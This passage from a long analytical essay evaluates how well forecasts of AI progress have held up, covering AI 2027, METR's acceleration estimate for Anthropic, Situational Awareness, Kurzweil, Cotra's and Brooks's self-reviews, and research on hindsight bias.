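Some of the scenario's predictions for mid-2026 had also failed in ways that a speed multiplier doesn't capture. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computation a priority. The forecasters found no sign of this, so it can't be described as happening at 75% of the predicted speed. The story was more accurate about the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones, which was about seven months rather than the predicted six. OpenAI and Anthropic had not become as secure as the story's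 OpenBrain, which by then could resist criminal hackers and disgruntled employees.

### Testing the feedback loop

The central mechanism of *AI 2027* is AI speeding up AI research. Almost all the predictions the forecasters graded in February covered the period before this feedback was supposed to matter much. Someone who expected no feedback could have made the same predictions for 2025 about revenue, computation and benchmark scores by extending trends. They would have received the same multiplier, so the multiplier doesn't help decide between the two views.

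Even the good match on time horizons is weak evidence about the mechanism, because a curve that will later accelerate looks much like steady growth at first. The two differ clearly by the end of 2026, for which the forecasters' target is an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's record in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours by December would require the horizon to double about every six weeks, several times faster than METR's trend. METR's tasks are too short to check whether a model has reached that horizon.

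The assumption that one multiplier will hold throughout the scenario is also doubtful if the feedback loop is real. A small delay in automating research postpones the help AI would have given afterwards, which causes further delay. But unexpectedly strong feedback would bring the remaining events closer together, even if the earlier ones arrived slowly.

Only one graded item, the research speed-up, bears directly on the scenario's mechanism. It was well behind schedule in August, but three months later the forecasters thought it was ahead.

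### How the forecasters' dates moved

The AI 2027 team pushed their forecasts to later dates during 2025, largely because they changed how they modelled the automation of AI research. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to correct news reports about this revision by showing that their medians had shifted gradually. The team then moved their forecasts to earlier dates in 2026.

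| Date in 2026 | Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% | Automated coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) | |
| April | No new estimate | Automated coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift for Lifland | Newer METR data, faster growth in horizons and a lower requirement |
| August | 70% to 90% | Slightly earlier | New methods that gave similar dates |
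| November | Five months ahead on the speed-up caused by AI | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's report on Anthropic |

"Automated coding" in the table means that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A later milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

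In August the forecasters added two methods to their usual one based on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. One uses company revenue. The other, which they preferred, assumes that the coding speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when coding is fully automated. The speed-up minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

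All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the result is sensitive to his estimates. Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speed-up in April, and the forecasters used the company's surveys to calculate a doubling time of about three and a half months. Those figures would put full automation in January 2027.

Kokotajlo also used the multiplier as a check. At 75% of the scenario's pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He moved his forecast only one month earlier as a result, so the grading contributed little to the revisions.

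From August, the forecasters also made all their dates conditional on development going as fast as technically possible. This makes the dates clearer but harder to grade. If companies or governments deliberately slow development and a milestone arrives late, critics can't tell how much of the delay was due to forecasting error.

### November's reversal

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

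In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implied for *AI 2027*. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the scenario reaches this speedup five months later than it actually happened. Counting from April 2025, events had therefore covered 24 months of the scenario in 19 months, about 1.3 times the scenario's pace.

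This was the first result on which believers and sceptics of the feedback loop would have disagreed in advance. It was also unlikely under the forecasters' own model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 by November. In August he had thought a superhuman AI researcher was about as likely to arrive before 2029 as after. Now he and his colleagues all expected one in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

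They reached the new date by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in the speed-up gained from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
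| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

These are less independent than they look, since they rely heavily on evidence from one company over about a year. The first has another weakness. If fewer than 4% of a model's runs match what happened, those runs may have had the right values, but if the model has a structural error, they share it. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of explanation and could not reach a firm conclusion.

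How far the world is ahead of *AI 2027* depends on METR's rough estimates. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If it were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would bring the rate to only 1.24 times the old one. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumed, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. The low end of METR's range would therefore put the world well behind the scenario, though the central estimate puts it slightly ahead.

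Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of their conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Cotra, who now works at METR, called for far more concrete evidence.

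Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. He thinks Anthropic may have progressed faster because it had more computation for experiments, as distinct from training. He also argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence much later accept that research may speed up, but think AI will then lack the data to master other fields, so METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds.

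This second objection is strong against forecasts of AI that surpasses experts in everything, but weaker against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, where his doubt about the cause matters more. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought people were right to move their predicted dates earlier, though some were moving them too far and others should have moved them months before.

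That same month, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reached the opposite conclusion about the scenario, using data OpenAI had released on the length of real tasks that AI completes inside the company. At 80% reliability, that length grew far more slowly between June and October than on the curve in *AI 2027*. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that the gap between forecasts and actual work is widening.

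Both findings could be correct. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks while OpenAI's staff still have to break messy projects into small pieces. But *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up the messy work too, so data from Anthropic on real tasks would test the scenario better than either finding.

### Grading *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made many of the same predictions as AI 2027, including AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. It is an argument rather than a month-by-month story, so a grader has no trajectory to rescale. In March 2026 a reader used Claude to check the essay's main claims against evidence from the web, had Gemini criticise the results, and published marks for each theme.

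The scorecard gave one of its harshest verdicts to Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the scorecard listed $60 billion as the best figure so far. A commenter objected that a miss of less than twofold wasn't that bad, especially before April. The scorecard's creator agreed that the mark seemed harsh and softened the wording.

The commenter had a good point about timing. The AI Futures Project assumed that Anthropic's revenue would grow at least fivefold a year. At the low end of that range, going from $60 billion to $100 billion takes about four months, and three months remained before the deadline. A grader in March could have called the prediction doubtful but should have left it open.

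A second reader keeps a running scorecard with simpler verdicts. At one point, the reader judged Aschenbrenner on track on AI capabilities, growth in computation and capital spending, but wrong to predict that openly available models would fall far behind, because the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. AGI by 2027 and a government-run AGI project were still undecided. Another commenter then suggested that Chinese companies were keeping up by training on the leading models' output, and the reader wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be a fairer verdict on open models.

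Other readers complained that the March scorecard paid too little attention to the arms race, which they considered central to the essay, and the scorecard's creator added a section on China. One reader saw no evidence of a race, and another thought China's government was hindering its own AI companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. Averaging across themes would let Aschenbrenner's success on spending and computation offset a poor result on the race, even though his case for what governments should do depends much more on the race.

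## Forecasters who grade themselves

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and Kokotajlo went through his own essay with Collier. Forecasters often grade their own work, partly because few other people have the time. Forecasters also know things outsiders don't, such as what they meant by a phrase and how they reached a number.

In December 2024, for example, Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning about $17 billion a year by the end of 2025. The figure turned out to be $30.5 billion. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, but she had taken it to mean revenue for the whole year, which came to almost exactly $17 billion. In a correction nobody else could have made, she rejected this apparent excuse on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She realised that she must have reached her number by multiplying the survey's starting value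 by a growth factor, so the misreading had made no difference.

Forecasters' private knowledge of what they meant gives them room to be lenient when they grade themselves. They choose which of their sentences count as predictions, decide what a vague word meant, award themselves partial credit and explain why a miss doesn't discredit their reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues note in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A forecaster who reads it as 90% when the event happens and 10% when it doesn't gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 either way.

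### Tetlock's defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts react when their forecasts fail. In his largest study, described in Cato Unbound, some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions, and the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* reports on research in which he asked experts about the future of countries such as the Soviet Union and interviewed them again once the outcome was known. Experts who had been 80% confident were right only about half the time, and those who were wrong tended to reinterpret events to fit their theories.

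When their forecasts failed, one of the experts' favourite defences was that the predicted event had almost happened. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* also lists bad luck and being wrong only about the timing. Other experts told Tetlock that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that they had made the safer mistake.

Any of these can be true. A grader can test them by asking whether the forecaster would accept the same argument from an opponent, or apply it to a success. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six Olympiad problems in 2024, which had often been enough for gold in earlier years. Anyone who predicted gold that year could fairly call it a near miss, because the contest publishes its marks. But the systems that won gold in 2025 scored exactly the cutoff, so a forecaster who wants partial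 credit for 2024 should also admit that the 2025 success was narrow.

A forecaster can reasonably defend a forecast about the order or pace of events by saying "it will happen later", as long as they say how much later. Otherwise they could use the same defence every year. The pace multiplier for *AI 2027* provides a new deadline. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff should be over by mid-2029, and if it isn't, the defence has failed too.

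A forecaster can blame a missed forecast on an unmet condition if the original forecast included that condition and somebody else can check it. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its dates conditional on companies developing AI as fast as they can. A company's two-month pause in training could explain a delay of roughly two months, but not a delay of two years.

The "safer mistake" defence confuses a forecast with a decision. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of taking over AI research this year but says 40% so that governments will prepare. If 10% is right, the exaggeration doubles the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18. A 10% risk may be good reason for a government to prepare, but the forecast should still be 10%. Cotra kept the two separate in January 2026, when she gave near-full automation of AI research that year a 10% chance and wrote that most likely "nothing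 too crazy" would happen, but still argued that people were badly unprepared.

### Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and he reported the first two groups together as 86% of the total.

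Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published it as *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2013. He divided the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, also rated them, though less rigorously. He repeated the exercise with new volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

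| Year predicted | Graders | Correct or mostly correct | Undecided or partly correct | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | About 24% | About 10% | About 65% |

Kurzweil's figure for 2009 is 44 percentage points higher than the more generous outside group's. Armstrong's 25 extra statements explain little of the gap. If all of them had been false, Kurzweil would still have had 127 right out of 172, or 74%. Small delays don't explain it either, because Armstrong told his volunteers to accept anything that had come true by 2011.

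Much of the gap probably comes from how Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct on evidence that included phones in shirt pockets and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and called this essentially correct after counting the printer on a desk and the cores inside one processor. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a processor with several cores is still one computer.

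Some of Kurzweil's corrections are fair. A critic said he was wrong to predict displays that project images directly onto the eye, but such displays existed, and he had never said they would be common. He also complained that critics chose their examples selectively, and cited one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones out of 147.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the predictions are counted. In his earlier review of the same book, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. One passage in the book says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads are still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately gives Kurzweil 50% on this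 passage, even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

Kurzweil goes further than most in defending his timing. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer passes in 2033. He says that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor thinks he is wrong by centuries. This is a good reply to Kapor, but a prediction that gives a date shouldn't get full marks if it comes true four years late.

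People also tend to drop the qualification "essentially" when they repeat the score. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that 86% of the predictions were correct and 78% were "exactly to the year". An article by AI for Good quotes him as saying that 86% were correct to the year.

### What the outside graders agreed on

For the 2019 predictions, 34 people made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. The standard deviation of a statement's ratings on the five-point scale averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the assessors chose each extreme, so the assessors agreed moderately well. They were unanimous on five statements, rating all of them false. The statement they disagreed about most had a standard deviation of 1.7, and Armstrong suspected the words "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" were the cause. Disagreement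 among outside graders can identify vague predictions, although the graders can't settle what those predictions mean.

Armstrong told the assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019, and a commenter pointed out that both predictions came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. Without this instruction, a lenient grader could have called them right but a year late, and credited Kurzweil's theory of technological progress for changes the pandemic caused.

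Kurzweil forecasts mostly by extending exponential trends in computing. Armstrong thought the results for 2009 supported those trends, and that people should trust the trends more than Kurzweil's assessment of his own record. Armstrong also suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have done much worse, but nobody had collected other predictions from that time for comparison.

The programmer Dan Luu is less generous, finding that only 7% of the predictions on a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts were correct. He also faults Kurzweil's trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029 but was still using the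 same method. Luu thinks this is typical of poor forecasters, who rarely examine their errors seriously and instead cite a few earlier successes to promote their next predictions.

### What Cotra changed

Cotra has published several reviews of her own forecasts, with enough reasoning to show whether she changed her method or only her numbers. In her January 2026 review, she found that she had overestimated 2025 progress on almost every benchmark and underestimated revenue. FrontierMath was the exception among the benchmarks, because she made her forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3's result.

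She attributed part of the revenue miss to the survey's starting value, which was too low. Her forecast implied 3.8-fold growth, which would have given $24 billion from the corrected starting value of $6.4 billion, so the error accounts for about half of the miss. This is a legitimate use of the "conditions" defence, because other people can check the starting value.

The other half came from expecting too little growth, and her next forecast hardly changed in this respect. For December 2026 she predicted annualised revenue of $110 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best estimate for 2025, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would give about $150 billion. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because Planned Obsolescence gives her reasoning along with the number.

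She also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 15 points above the record at the time. The index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she extended the trend almost unchanged, although she had overestimated most benchmarks the year before.

Her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon failed sooner. She had predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% interval from about 15 to 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected this to about 12 in early March. Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that month. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably.

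Cotra traced the error to the doubling time. She had assumed about two doublings a year, starting from five hours. The doubling time since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the 2025 rate of one doubling every three and a half months would have given 54. She concluded that she should have relied on the previous year instead of the previous seven.

Her revision corrects a parameter error. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, about what the 2025 rate gives starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February. But METR's tasks are too short to measure a 100-hour horizon, as she acknowledged, so the new forecast will be harder to grade than the old one.

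She also questioned the structure of the forecast. A company can usefully split a year-long software project into many smaller jobs, unlike a one-hour debugging job. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and other agents can divide up the work, they might make progress on projects of any length. The time a project takes one person would then be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

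Even so, she left her probability of full automation of AI research that year at about 10%. Other forecasters had since told her that 10% seemed high, but the new evidence made it seem right again. She also no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out automation soon. Her view of AI's abilities had therefore changed much more than her published probability did.

### Ten tasks and two AI graders

In January Cotra had also named ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about 20% for each of the five harder ones. A follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

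| Area | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film fit for a festival | Not yet |
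| Making games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable answered that AI had probably organised one but nobody had documented it publicly, while Sol answered that it probably hadn't happened yet. She leaned towards Sol's answer but marked the task unclear. Fable also initially rated the four-minute video as done, but when she asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

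On the visual novel prediction, both models cited games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had put more work into those games than the single paragraph of instructions her prediction allowed. The models' agreement was weak evidence because both relied on sellers' claims.

AI models can search far more material than one forecaster can, but they didn't grade Cotra's predictions independently, because she wrote the questions and made the final rulings. She could make the grading more independent by giving each model the original predictions without her name or probabilities, and by requiring a documented example before it marks a task as done.

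Cotra's own rulings did not especially favour her score. Suppose AI finishes the year having done four of the five easier tasks and none of the harder ones, apart from the disputed mathematics paper. Her Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.10 if the paper doesn't count and 0.16 if it does. She leaned towards counting it. But her views on AI may also bias her grading, because she believes that people are unprepared for fast AI progress, and counting the paper makes progress look faster.

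The wording of one prediction also changed. In January, the target in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of her post was a win rate at Slay the Spire 2 "comparable to a top player". In August, she quoted it as a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is an easier target. She may have clarified the prediction in between. AI hadn't reached either target, so the change didn't affect the verdict, but it would have if an AI had met only the easier one.

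Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are easier for AI. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it was just as true in January, when she didn't mention it. If she had, she could also have predicted that AI would reach these milestones early and tested that prediction.

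### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, has kept his wording fixed for much longer. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He marks each event as happening "no earlier than" or "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he has never altered the original predictions and only adds comments beside them. He judged that they had held up well but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

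Because the wording of his predictions is fixed, readers can dispute his verdicts. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now counts large language models as this, while conceding that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. But language models are a form of deep learning. His January summary omits the words "beyond deep learning", which makes the prediction look much better.

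In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks (2026) judged seven predictions before their dates had arrived. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and he counted all six as correct. One was that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and he remarked that the prediction itself was probably "wildly optimistic".

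A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon. This makes it a fair test of companies' promises of quick results, which Brooks was answering with many of his predictions, but it can't show that he judged the timing well. He thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, are far too early, and still expects to mark them as "not wrong". The "by" dates are more demanding. The seventh prediction was that regular suborbital tourist flights, more than one a week, would begin by 2026. After Blue Origin paused its flights to concentrate on the Moon, Brooks wrote that he had been too optimistic and that external events usually delay new technology. He didn't use the pause as an excuse, although he also says in the same post that both of the spaceflight predictions he was closing were correct.

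Brooks is less strict when grading his predictions about driverless taxis. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a technology seems to have arrived but hidden people are doing part of the work. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker, and during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 so many sent requests at once that stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks has a point about what companies had promised, but he made the rule seven years after the predictions. For his prediction that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he instead agreed to count services with remote help. This is a better way to handle an unclear definition, because his prediction still stands even under the reading that is less favorable to him.

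A scorecard also leaves out whatever the forecaster didn't predict. In 2018 Brooks nearly forecast that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided he knew too little about it. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. His five newer predictions, for the decade to 2036, are less precise than the old ones. One says that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and scoring it may require a panel of outsiders to decide what counts as pathetic.

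### Separating knowledge from leniency

Forecasters could combine Brooks's fixed table with probabilities and explanations like Cotra's, which would make his table more informative and her reviews easier to check. They could publish all of this when they make their predictions, along with any conditions and the longest delay that would still earn partial credit. Every prediction would then be counted, including those that turned out badly wrong.

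Outside graders would still lack the forecaster's knowledge of what the predictions meant. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested measuring how much this matters by showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many verdicts changed. If the share they rated correct rose from 42% to 60%, for example, his explanations would account for 18 points of the 44-point gap between their rating and his own. The other 26 points would come from predictions he rated correct but couldn't persuade them to accept.

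## Hindsight bias in judging AI forecasts

Outside graders have less reason than the forecaster to be lenient, but they also know how events turned out, which makes it hard to judge how difficult a forecast was at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. Because the outcome now looks obvious, graders with this bias give too little credit to forecasters who predicted it and are too harsh on those who missed it.

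### The British and the Gurkhas

The founding experiment on hindsight bias dates from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence on how the war ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the groups read a false one. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account.

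| Ending | Readers who knew no ending | Readers who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events he used. In every one, readers who believed an ending gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. The average rise was still 9.2 points when other students tried to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and 8.7 points when students guessed what uninformed students had answered.

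Believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If AI milestones have the same effect, someone who in 2021 would have given AI an 8% chance of Olympiad gold, as Christiano did, will now feel that about 15% would have been reasonable, which is nearly Yudkowsky's figure.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. One set of students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale, giving it 4.3 if they knew no ending, 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Readers can be just as selective with old AI forecasts. Now that reasoning models exist, Kokotajlo's remark that developers would make models "run longer" seems central to his 2021 essay, and the passages on Diplomacy are easy to dismiss as incidental.

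Later research suggests that the effect is often small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failures. Citing hindsight bias is therefore not enough to dismiss a judgement about the past. The bias matters most when a dispute depends on a difference of a few percentage points, as the Olympiad bet did.

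### Misremembering one's own forecast

People also misremember their own forecasts. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) is an early report of a study published in 1975. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the researchers asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, then to say which events they thought had happened.

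About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. This was more common after three to six months (84%) than after two weeks (67%). Only 57% mostly made the opposite error of remembering too low a probability for events that hadn't happened. On the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would typically remember giving it about 61% if it seemed to have happened, and about 20% if it didn't. These figures are rough because some points on the lines rest on five or fewer answers.

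The students also forgot how often they had been wrong. By their own account, 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance happened, but almost none of the events they remembered putting below 30% did. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this would stop people from learning. Someone who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% may decide to prepare for events at 50%, and will then be unprepared again when the next event they put at 30% happens.

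Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe three levels of the bias. The lowest is distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), the next is the belief that the outcome was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and the highest is the belief that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). All three appear in arguments about AI timelines, and checking each requires different evidence.

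### What Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky began a dispute about Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote *Biological Anchors*, that is difficult mainly because it relies on memory. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked readers to check his belief that the foundation, and much of the effective altruism movement around it, had held bad views about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. He also believed that these views had controlled funding, and that their holders had promoted them publicly to the detriment of saner ones.

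Published documents, including Cotra's forecast and her later revision, settle part of this, but they can't show what Open Philanthropy's staff thought in private. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential 2018 talk given by roughly two people who worked closely with the foundation. According to the commenter, the speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but kept quiet because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

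If the commenter remembers the talk correctly, the public record makes the foundation's circle look more sceptical of short timelines than it was. But the commenter was recalling the talk after years of rapid AI progress, and the Nixon students made most of their errors under similar conditions. The speakers' confidentiality also prevents anyone from checking the account. Notes from the talk would be better evidence than even many sincere recollections.

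Yudkowsky published his critique of Cotra's method in 2021, so part of his case has a written record. He now describes the critique as "clearly correct in retrospect". He also says he expected it to have almost no effect on the foundation, but readers can verify that only if he wrote it down at the time. Another participant replied that many people in the movement had expected AI even later than Cotra did, so her work moved them in the right direction. Both could be right, since Cotra's forecast might have been less accurate than her best critic's view but more accurate than what most of her readers believed.

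### Whether the 2021 essay was daring

After *AI 2027* came out, a reader went back to *What 2026 looks like* and found it surprisingly prescient, while the new scenario seemed ordinary. The reader wondered whether the two works differed so much. In 2021 the reader had barely known how deep learning worked, and perhaps the best-informed people of that year would have found the older essay just as ordinary.

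Kokotajlo replied that insiders had indeed found it less wild than everyone else did, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. He guessed that two-thirds of the difference came from what the reader had learned since 2021, and one-third from *AI 2027* being more cautious.

The reader's doubt concerns inevitability, the second level of hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs, an outcome seems more inevitable to people when they can explain it with a more coherent story. This may be especially unfair to scenario forecasts such as Kokotajlo's, because the better he explained how each year would lead to the next, the more obvious the sequence looks now that much of it has happened.

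The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 and that year's superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred. Their questions don't match Kokotajlo's exactly, but their answers suggest that fast progress was far from the default expectation at the time, even among people who had thought about it. The evidence about staff at OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker because it consists of Kokotajlo's memory of friendly comments, and people who found the essay foolish may not have told him.

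If the insiders did agree with Kokotajlo, the essay's success can't show that his model was better than theirs, because both made the outcome about equally probable. It would still be evidence for their shared view over that of the surveyed researchers. Kokotajlo thinks the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things while nobody else does, and then extrapolate fairly simply. This skill gives him less of an advantage now that far more people are watching the same things.

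### Judging a 2020 number with later data

The third level, foreseeability, comes up when critics say that Cotra should have known how fast algorithms were improving. She assumed gains of roughly 1.3-fold a year, while later estimates are about threefold. Critics can call her figure a parameter error without bias, because later data shows that it was too low. But only evidence from 2020 can establish whether she could have known this at the time.

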